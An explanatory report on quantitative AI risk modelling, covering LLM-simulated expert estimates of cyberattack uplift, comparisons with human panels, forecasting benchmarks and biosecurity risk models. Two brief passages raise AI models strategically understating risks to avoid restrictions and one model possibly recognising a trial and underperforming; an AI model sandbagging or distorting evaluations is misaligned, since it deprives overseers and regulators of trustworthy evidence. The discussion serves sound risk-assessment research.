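The estimator produces each answer in two stages. Benchmarks often describe a task in only a sentence or a paragraph, so it first works out what the task involves, how hard it is and what else an AI model that solved it could do for an attacker. In the second stage, it is given this analysis and the baseline, and sets the lowest and highest plausible values. It is instructed to check that range for overconfidence or underconfidence, and to compare what the range implies with real attacks, before giving a final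 estimate with reasons.

Murray and colleagues tried a second round of estimates but settled on one round because the second made little difference to quality. Human panels usually benefit from a second round, but five personas run on the same language model share the same training and may have little new information to exchange. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the estimator's uplift values for implausible ones.

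### SaferAI's own tests

In a December 2025 SaferAI technical report, *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation*, Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues tested the estimator. It passed four tests, according to Murray and colleagues' summary of the results.

Only one of these tests had known right answers. In it, the estimator read descriptions of Cybench tasks and predicted their First Solve Times, and its predictions reflected real differences in difficulty. But First Solve Time measures how long a human team takes to solve a puzzle, and an estimator could predict that well even if its estimates about criminals were poor.

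Two other tests did concern risk, but they checked only whether the estimates moved in sensible directions, so an estimator could pass both with numbers that were all ten times too low. In one, the estimated chance of a successful attack rose as the benchmark tasks got harder. In the other, it moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the target better defended.

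The remaining test compared the estimator with two groups of human experts, and its estimates and reasons closely matched those of one group. That was probably the group that expected AI to help less, since Murray and colleagues say the estimator tends to agree with the more conservative experts.

Murray and colleagues also checked the estimator for consistency. For AI models with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench, they had it work out the uplift from each result separately. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but an estimator that ignored the benchmark results would have given the same answer both times.

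### One scenario, two sets of estimates

The most direct check of LLM risk estimates compared them with those of nine human experts for the same scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Murray and colleagues found that the LLM's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

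These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the estimates for the number of gangs and for attempts per gang were both 70% lower, they would imply only 9% as many attacks. Even a 6% gap matters if it is always in the same direction, because estimating each of five attack steps 6% too low would lower the estimated overall success rate by 27%. In the full comparison, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the estimator's.

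Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator may systematically understate total risk. The human estimates could also be too high. Their mean was above the 75th percentile of their distribution, so a few very high values account for part of the gap.

The estimator's five personas also disagreed less with one another than the nine experts did, and the uncertainty in the personas' total hardly depended on how capable the AI model was. The experts became much less certain about the most capable models, which seems right, since no such model existed at the time. The estimator therefore probably understates the high end of the distribution, which matters most to a cautious regulator.

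For some factors, the estimator gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt's definition of the hardest task rules this out. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates reflected each task's relevance to the attack, or that they reflected difficulty more accurately than the paper's ranking did. The human experts saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. In the other eight scenarios, which had no human estimates for comparison, the estimator sometimes gave a lower risk with AI than without it.

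### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, use a panel of five language-model personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The panel follows the steps of a human Delphi study, with another instance of the language model as mediator. Lorenz and Fritz adapted the personas from SaferAI's cyber paper, which Fritz co-authored, so their work is not a fully independent check on SaferAI's approach.

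Lorenz and Fritz ran the panel on GPT-5.1 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They first hid one known benchmark result at a time and asked the panel to predict it. On Cybench, they gave the panel descriptions of 16 AI agents and the scores of 15, and asked it to estimate the missing score. They ran the same test with 12 agents on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 software vulnerabilities, and with 10 agents on BountyBench's three types of task (detecting, exploiting and patching flaws). The correlations between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

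This result should be compared with what a simple rule would achieve. On BountyBench, predicting the average score for the type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the rule was to predict each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores. That always gives a correlation of −1, because the higher an agent's score, the lower the average of the rest. Copying the score of the most similar agent would have been a stronger baseline. One persona did something close to that when it put GPT-4o at about 30%, between OpenAI's o3-mini at 22.5% and Claude Opus at 38%.

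A high correlation also doesn't rule out predictions that are consistently too high or too low. In a revised version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz grouped the predictions by size and compared each group's average with the real scores. On BountyBench and Cybench, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. On CyberGym, they were detectable but small, at about two to five percentage points.

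The panel did use the evidence it received. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to about zero or below. Most of the useful information was in the agent descriptions.

All of these results concern benchmark performance. The panel predicted how well one AI agent would do on a test from how well similar agents had done on it. A risk model requires an estimate of how well criminals would do with an AI model that has a certain score, and skill at predicting test results is only weak evidence of skill at making that estimate.

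### Did the models already know the answers?

A language model could also do well on such tests by remembering published results. BountyBench and CyberGym were released after both models' training data ended, but an early version of Cybench was released before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked each model for the Cybench scores without supplying any other results. The average error was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the full procedure. When they counted only agents whose results were published after the training data ended, the full procedure's errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory therefore explains little of the models' success on Cybench.

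They also repeated a study by Bamber and colleagues (2019), in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The original results were old enough to be in the training data, yet neither model reproduced them. For 2050 under strong warming, both gave a median rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. This is evidence against memorisation, but it also shows that a panel can predict benchmark scores well and still be far from human experts on a different subject.

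### Agreement with two human panels

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the Cybench pilot on malware to get a comparison closer to AI risk. The estimates of the pilot's two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5.0 points of those from Group A, which expected more help from AI than Group B did. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher, so they were nearly 30 points above Group B's.

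Lorenz and Fritz stress that GPT-5.1 was closer to one human group than the two groups were to each other. This standard is easy to meet, because each group had only two or three experts for the harder tasks. SaferAI's estimator, by contrast, seems to have matched the cautious group. When the human groups disagree this much, a language model has a good chance of being close to one of them, and the match is little evidence of which group is right.

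### How many gangs?

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's longer ransomware study. For probabilities, both language models again stayed close to the human medians. For counts they diverged sharply, as these final estimates for an AI model that saturates the benchmark show:

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs (median) | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
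| Attempts per gang per year (median) | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

If AI changed only the number of attempts, the baseline damage of $102 million a year would rise to about $430 million using GPT-5.1's medians, $610 million using the humans' and $8 billion using Opus 4.1's. With a limit of $1 billion, the AI model would need safeguards according to Opus 4.1's medians but none according to GPT-5.1's.

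An analyst can't fix this by applying a standard correction to language models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the nine experts, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, estimated almost six times as many gangs. The comparison also depends on how the analyst summarises the experts' answers. The experts' first-round average for the number of gangs was 52, almost twice GPT-5.1's 27, but the final medians were 30 and 27.

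A sensible explanation is also little evidence that an estimate is right. Both panels mentioned law enforcement, market saturation and the limited capacity of ransomware suppliers about equally often, but put very different numbers on them. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written explanations by 11 patterns of reasoning. Once they accounted for which panel had answered which question, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

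### When the humans may be wrong

One disagreement between the human experts and the language models came from the wording of a question. The worksheet said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. It asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks, which without AI is $165,000 (30% of $550,000). Four of the five personas on each language model started from about $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the intended reading. After they reworded the question to say so, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI model was within 6% of that figure.

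But the risk model's own baseline also uses $165,000. If nobody adjusted the human answers for the payment rate, those answers were more than three times too high, and the personas would have been right to disagree. Murray and colleagues note that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Here, the human figures may have been a poor standard even for a question with fairly simple arithmetic.

The same case shows a weakness in the personas' discussion. After the mediator's summary, one Opus 4.1 persona cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and "should moderate downward". It gave no reason to think that the majority had understood the question better.

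### Five personas, one model

The personas are meant to recreate the variety of a human panel, but they add little of it. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only two or three points.

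*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites research in which expert personas improved the answers, so personas may still be worth including. But five personas on one language model are more like one expert asked five times than five experts. Their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right, and the spread in their final answers is too narrow to measure uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread before discussion and at the disagreement between language models.

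### How well do language models forecast?

Unlike these studies, forecasting tournaments use questions about real events whose outcomes later become known. Researchers usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

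According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly beat always forecasting 50%. Later, the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions where lower scores are better, leading models from 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. The general public scored about 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096.

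Professional forecasters were still ahead of language models in early 2025. The forecasting platform Metaculus titled its report on that quarter's tournament "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). Language models have improved greatly since then, so that result is a poor guide to how current ones would compare. The improvement may not be uniform, however. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most".

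Even an excellent tournament record would not fully establish that a language model can make these estimates well. Tournament questions are about whether an event will happen by a certain date, so the forecasts can be checked. The estimator has to say how often ransomware attacks would succeed if criminals had an AI model of a given ability, and there will never be a known answer to check that estimate against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk, but suggests that similar benchmarks could.

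### A model that estimates the danger of models

Using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is somewhat circular. In SaferAI's cyber models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the estimator, and its own Cybench score also defined the current state of AI. Claude was in effect estimating how much its own abilities would help criminals, although the prompts described a hypothetical AI model that could solve a given task and did not name Claude.

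The ordinary danger is that language models' training data gives a misleading picture of what such models can do, and that their estimates share the mistake. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises the stranger possibility that, as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, they might strategically distort their answers, for example by understating a risk that would lead to restrictions. None of the tests above checked for such distortion. Using language models from several companies would make a coordinated distortion less likely, but the models learn from much of the same text and may share its errors.

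Policymakers may also be reluctant to accept a limit based on a language model's estimates, even accurate ones, because human experts have an institutional standing that software lacks. The workshop report therefore favours combining experts and models, with people overseeing the automated estimates. An inexpensive way to do this would be to run the whole questionnaire on several language models first, correct any ambiguous questions, and then have the experts focus on the factors where the models disagree most. In the ransomware scenario, the experts would start with the number of gangs.

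## What did the first nine cyber risk models estimate?

Murray and colleagues published their results in December 2025, using a language model for most of the estimates. With the best AI models of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in two.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack | Risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | An amateur working alone | Small and mid-sized firms, regional banks | Gets into a mailbox and changes the bank details on a real invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
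| Data theft | One to three people | Clinics, law firms, schools | Logs in with bought passwords and threatens to publish files | Higher |
| Login theft | One to three people | Small and mid-sized firms | Emails malware that collects logins, then sells them | Higher |
| Traffic flood | About ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Overloads a website for hours or days, sometimes for ransom | Higher |
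| Small-firm ransomware | About ten professionals | Firms with 75–250 employees | Exploits a software flaw, copies files and encrypts them | Higher |
| Large-firm ransomware | About ten professionals | Firms with up to a few thousand employees | The same | Lower |
| Smaller utility | A leading state-level group | An electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Moves from the office network to the control systems and cuts power | Higher |
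| Larger utility | A leading state-level group | An electricity company with 7–9 million customers | The same | Higher |
| Espionage | A leading state's top cyber unit | A large weapons maker | Steals designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

In the login-theft scenario, most of the harm comes later, when ransomware gangs use the stolen logins. Murray and colleagues modelled the thieves in detail but only roughly estimated the cost of those later attacks. None of the nine scenarios involves a self-spreading worm such as WannaCry. The research organisation GovAI models such worms separately in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

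### Two levels of AI

Each scenario has two AI settings. The first combines the best published results as of October 2025: 55% on Cybench from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench from OpenAI's Codex. It therefore describes a composite rather than a real system. AI models have improved greatly since then.

The second setting is a hypothetical model that saturates both benchmarks, meaning it can reliably solve the hardest of BountyBench's 47 tasks and a Cybench task that ranks 38th of 42.

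In both settings, every attacker in the scenario makes full use of the AI model, no safeguards limit them, and defences don't change. The results therefore show what AI could add under these conditions and don't forecast crime in a particular year. Better defences would reduce the damage, but Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives the example of small infrastructure operators, which will probably be slow to adopt the latest tools.

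### How much did risk rise?

Phishing had the largest increase with late-2025 AI. The LLM estimator's stated reasons were that existing models could write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so the estimate depends more on the LLM's prior information about AI than on the benchmark scores.

Outside phishing, the size of the uplift had no clear link to the attackers' skill. Such a link would be hard to detect from only nine scenarios, because their targets and methods also differ.

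Estimated risk rose again between late-2025 AI and AI that saturates the benchmark, and the increase may come in jumps. For the larger utility, the estimator repeatedly said that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to saturate the benchmark probably could. A company that extrapolated smoothly from today's risk could miss such a jump.

Murray and colleagues show most of these results only as charts, but they give figures for ransomware attacks on small firms. These are the most likely values for the main factors, with the AI columns taken from the LLM estimator:

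| Risk factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
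| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Most of the changes were modest, and one was slightly negative. The most likely total was about $103 million a year with late-2025 AI and $196 million with saturating AI. The $102 million baseline is not directly comparable with these totals, because it is a product of most likely values and they are the peaks of simulated distributions.

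The ranges around those totals are wide. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation. A regulator with a $1 billion limit could not be 95% confident that either AI model met it, although both distributions peak far below that limit.

### Why did AI seem to lower risk?

Estimated risk fell below the baseline with late-2025 AI in the espionage and large-firm ransomware scenarios. Murray and colleagues give two explanations, which probably both contribute.

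One is friction, because the estimator's reasoning was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the large-firm scenario, the estimator applied this to the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, its reasoning was that a top state unit could probably limit the problem. Small reductions in several factors still compound, so if each of four factors falls by 10%, the total falls by 34%.

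The other explanation is statistical. Some baseline factors have a long upper tail, which raises their mean well above the most likely value. The estimator was given these ranges but often replaced them with much narrower, more symmetric ones. Suppose the most likely number of gangs is 10, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 60, for a PERT mean of 16.8. The estimator then estimates that AI would add one gang, and gives a most likely value of 11, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 20. The mean falls by about a third, to 11.5, even though the most likely value has risen by 10%.

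Murray and colleagues don't report how much of each decrease comes from narrower ranges. One way to find out is to have the estimator produce the baseline too, so that it sets the ranges on both sides of the comparison. Until someone does this, the two decreases are best read as showing no clear uplift, since a state's top cyber unit could stop using a tool that got in its way.

Narrower ranges can also exaggerate an increase. Without AI, the chance of gaining administrator rights at a small firm is most likely 70%, but the range runs from 25% to 90%, so the mean is below 70%. A narrow range centred on 70% would raise that mean even if AI gave no help. This does not seem to have happened in the small-firm model, where the estimator's range for this step was at least as wide as the baseline's. Still, the seven increases are not automatically more reliable than the two decreases.

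### Dividing the uplift among the factors

To see how AI raises risk, Murray and colleagues divide the change in each scenario among the four risk factors. This is awkward to do in dollars because the factors multiply, so each factor's share depends on the order in which they change. In the invented ransomware example from earlier, AI raised yearly damage from $100 million to about $238 million, and the chance of success rose from 10% to 15%. The higher success rate adds $50 million if it changes first, but about $79 million if it changes after the other factors have grown.

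Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order, namely the logarithm of its ratio to the baseline. Its share is that logarithm divided by the sum of all four, ignoring minus signs in the sum:

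share of factor *i* = ln(*rᵢ*) ÷ (|ln *r*₁| + |ln *r*₂| + |ln *r*₃| + |ln *r*₄|)

Here *r* is a factor's mean with AI divided by its mean without AI. For the invented example:

| Risk factor | Ratio | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1.2 | 0.182 | 21% |
| Attempts per gang | 1.2 | 0.182 | 21% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 47% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 11% |
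| Total | 2.376 | 0.865 | 100% |

A factor that falls gets a negative share. If damage per success had dropped by 10% instead of rising, its share would be about −12%. The shares don't show how large the uplift is. If the number of gangs rose by 1% and nothing else changed, that factor's share would be 100%.

No factor consistently dominated across the nine scenarios, and the same factor could account for most of the change in one scenario but contribute little, or even negatively, in another. With late-2025 AI, all four factors fell in the espionage scenario. Some factors also had negative shares in the data theft, login theft and traffic flood scenarios, which Murray and colleagues attribute to the same friction and narrow ranges.

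The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimator's rationale was that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. But for small-firm ransomware, its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%, so human estimates might have given this factor a larger share.

The shares show which factors changed, but not what caused the change. If AI makes attacks succeed more often, ransomware becomes more profitable and may attract new gangs. The method counts those gangs as a change in the number of actors, even though the higher success rate attracted them.

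### Which steps became easier?

Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the probability of success among the steps of an attack. Five steps generally mattered most: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other computers, and the final damaging act, such as encrypting files. Even their shares were inconsistent, and the share for getting in was negative in some scenarios.

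*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports the corresponding results for small-firm ransomware using the human experts' estimates. With late-2025 AI, most of the improvement came from gaining administrator rights, and spreading to other computers contributed little. At saturation, the contributions were more even. SaferAI also ranked the steps by how often attackers fail at them. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a greater obstacle than spreading, but with late-2025 AI the order reversed. A defender might therefore put more effort into separating parts of the network, so that an intruder with administrator rights still can't reach everything.

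That reversal may depend on how experts drew their ranges as well as on what AI can do. The most likely baseline values are 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading, which would make spreading the greater obstacle even without AI. SaferAI's order probably comes from the long lower tail of the range for gaining administrator rights.

### More successes, more attacks or bigger targets

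Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift that call for different responses. One is efficacy uplift, the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. Another is volume uplift, the same ratio for the total number of attacks (actors multiplied by attempts per actor). In the invented example, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 1.44, so there are 2.16 times as many successful attacks as without AI.

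Late-2025 AI raised the probability of success in every scenario except data theft and espionage. Saturating AI raised it further in all but espionage, where it stayed about the same. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft. The extra attacks probably explain why late-2025 AI raised total risk in the data-theft scenario without making attacks more likely to succeed. An organisation worried about this scenario should prepare for more break-in attempts.

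Target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues compared the paired scenarios. They found no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware. The number of gangs attacking small firms grew, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed, and the number of successful attacks followed a similar pattern.

The number of groups attacking the larger electricity company grew more than the number attacking the smaller one, especially between late-2025 AI and saturating AI. But successful attacks grew less against the larger company. AI might therefore encourage more groups to try an ambitious attack without helping them much to complete it.

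These comparisons are indirect because each scenario is modeled separately, and a gang in one model can't switch to another scenario. The method also fails for attacks that nobody attempts today. If amateurs never attack the control systems of uranium plants, the baseline is zero and the ratio can't be calculated.

### Which results can people use?

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can still help with "relative and directional analysis", such as deciding which risks to address first.

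A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that multiplying narrow estimates was the right way to reach a total. The commenter would instead show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for effects that the risk models leave out, such as attackers trying harder when crime is more profitable, or companies spending more on defence as losses grow.

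SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show which factors drive the risk. It conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the advantage of narrow questions. The commenter answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they actually disagree about the structure of the risk model, which the organisers chose. This criticism seems right about the totals. SaferAI has a stronger case for the breakdown by factor, which direct estimates of yearly damage would not provide. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

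For now, the comparison between late-2025 and saturating AI is more reliable than a comparison of either with the baseline, because the same estimator supplied the uplift estimates for both AI settings, while researchers working with crime statistics supplied the baseline ranges. Human experts also expected risk to rise with more capable AI. The direction of that result is largely unsurprising, because the questions defined the stronger model as able to do everything the weaker one could.

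The finding that AI acts through several factors is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the exact shares and gives companies a reason not to rely on a single test of hacking skill. The order of the nine scenarios is less certain, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some of them more than others. The high estimate for phishing is a reasonable basis for testing AI models' skill at deception, but not for ending tests of whether they help spies.

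## How else have evaluation results been turned into risk estimates?

Murray and colleagues use results from hacking benchmarks to estimate total yearly damage. Other researchers have started from laboratory trials, the cost of past attacks or broad bands of likelihood, and not all of them have produced a number.

### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

The closest counterpart to SaferAI's method comes from biology. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation multiplies six factors:

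expected deaths per year = people with the relevant education and money × share who could make a virus in a laboratory × share who would also succeed outside it × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Evaluation results enter the risk model through capability thresholds. An AI model would cross the "AI Lab Coach" threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could produce an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It would cross the "AI Ops Coach" threshold if expert judges gave attack plans written with its help an average score of 7 out of 9. The laboratory trial measures almost exactly the quantity the risk model needs, so nobody has to guess how success on a test task relates to a real attack.

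A trial on graduates still leaves most of the numbers to judgment:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
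| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Only the rise from 1% to 11% would come from the trial. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of non-PhDs who try. The rates of success outside the laboratory are unchanged in the summary table, which is surprising because the scenario includes the Ops Coach.

Multiplying the rows gives the expected number of attempts by people who could make a virus. Without AI, the PhDs account for 0.009 attempts a year, the graduates for 0.006 and the others for 0.002. With AI, these figures rise to 0.018, 0.132 and 0.04. The graduates' share of attempts rises from about a third to 70%, and nearly all the added risk comes from people without doctorates.

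The number of people who could make a virus depends partly on how long they would keep trying. Righetti looked for evidence in bomb plots and other terrorist preparations, and compared it with how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of the would-be attackers who would spend at least a month trying, about 32% would spend at least three months and 8% at least a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient would therefore add little risk. To add more, it would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

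Righetti assumes that a fifth of released viruses would cause an epidemic, most likely killing about 2.5 million people. In simulations, crossing both thresholds raises the median yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15%, the same as the median without AI, to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase in harm valued at about $100 billion. If AI could also identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

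Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. This gives the estimate some support, although they had seen Righetti's figures and may have anchored on them. Righetti says the extra $100 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition sets a threshold for how bad an outcome must be, while the $100 billion is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which involve no epidemic.

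### Forecasting the whole risk at once

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the total risk directly, much as the commenter on SaferAI's work had suggested. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for each of several capabilities, assuming AI had reached it.

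The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures knowledge of how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. These figures cover any human cause, so they aren't directly comparable with the estimates for lone attackers. They aren't independent of those estimates either, because Righetti used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters.

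Most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the abstract of the full study, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also passed a second test in the survey, which used long written questions about biological threats.

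The condition attached to the 1.5% forecast had therefore come true before the study appeared, but the risk was not necessarily 1.5% at that point. People who misjudged AI's progress by at least five years could also have misjudged its effects, in either direction. An expert who learned that AI had passed the test so early might decide that the test was easier than the work it was meant to represent.

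Later evidence gives some reason to think so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of biological uplift. Help with information is large and close to its ceiling, and help with design is substantial. Help with carrying out a whole operation is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily from one AI model to the next. One apparent fall, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, may be because the model recognised the trial and underperformed. The paper finds no single biological test suitable as the main indicator. The nearest candidate is a trial of how much AI helps experts, but only Anthropic runs such trials and outsiders can't replicate them.

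The forecasters also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models' weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. An AI company could not take credit for all of that reduction, because part of it depends on a law about DNA suppliers.

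### How much cheaper does AI make an attack?

Google DeepMind has linked test results to cyberattacks through the cost of an attack instead of its probability. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is dangerous mainly because it could make the most expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose to track these costs with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation. The basket has seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws. They chose these types partly by studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

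To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI, and any other costs. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the labour at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. Building the tools was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took about 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%.

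These shares limit how much AI can save an attacker. Suppose an attack costs $500,000, divided according to the average shares. A model that halves the cost of building the tools saves $90,000, or 18% of the total. A model that installs the malware for free saves only about $16,000, because installation takes 3% of the resources.

The evaluation used 50 unpublished hacking tasks that tested bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 11 of them. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection or identification and 30% of the malware tasks, but only 6% of the tasks on exploiting software flaws. Current models are much stronger, but the difference between skills is still a good reason not to rely on exploitation tests alone.

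The method has another advantage over SaferAI's. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model can represent AI's help with reconnaissance and tool preparation only as an increase in the number of attempts, yet those two stages cost the most in Google's survey. However, the 13 attacks were exceptionally damaging, and an ordinary ransomware gang may divide its budget differently.

Solving a task, however, doesn't show how much an attacker would save. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a "cost differential score" that would combine completion times, success rates and other measures, but they publish only the success rates and a heat map of possible savings. To turn even a reliable score into a risk estimate, somebody would have to judge how many more attacks criminals would launch if each cost 18% less, and SaferAI's experts disagreed strongly about a similar question.

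### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues want a network that gives the probability that AI has crossed a threshold and accounts for defenders as well as attackers. They deliberately made their sample threshold similar to the vague ones they criticise. AI crosses it by changing attackers' methods so much that defences fall behind, or by changing them in a "rapid or dramatic" way.

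They first split this into six activities, such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and social engineering. They then divide social engineering into narrower kinds of attack, including phishing, and list what phishing depends on. In their example network, factors such as the AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

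Two results from an experiment they cite show how numbers could enter. People clicked on 54% of AI-written, personally targeted phishing emails, compared with 12% of traditional ones. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without a false alarm. Suppose that half of all firms use a filter this good and the other half use none. An AI-written email then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.0275 × 0.54 ≈ 0.28

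If every firm had the filter, the probability would be 1.5%. In this example, persuading more firms to adopt the filter would change the risk far more than any further improvement in the emails. An analyst can also use the network to infer that, if an employee has clicked, there is a 97% chance that the firm had no filter (0.27 ÷ 0.277). Real attackers would look for ways past the filter, so the network also needs a node for how quickly defenders adapt.

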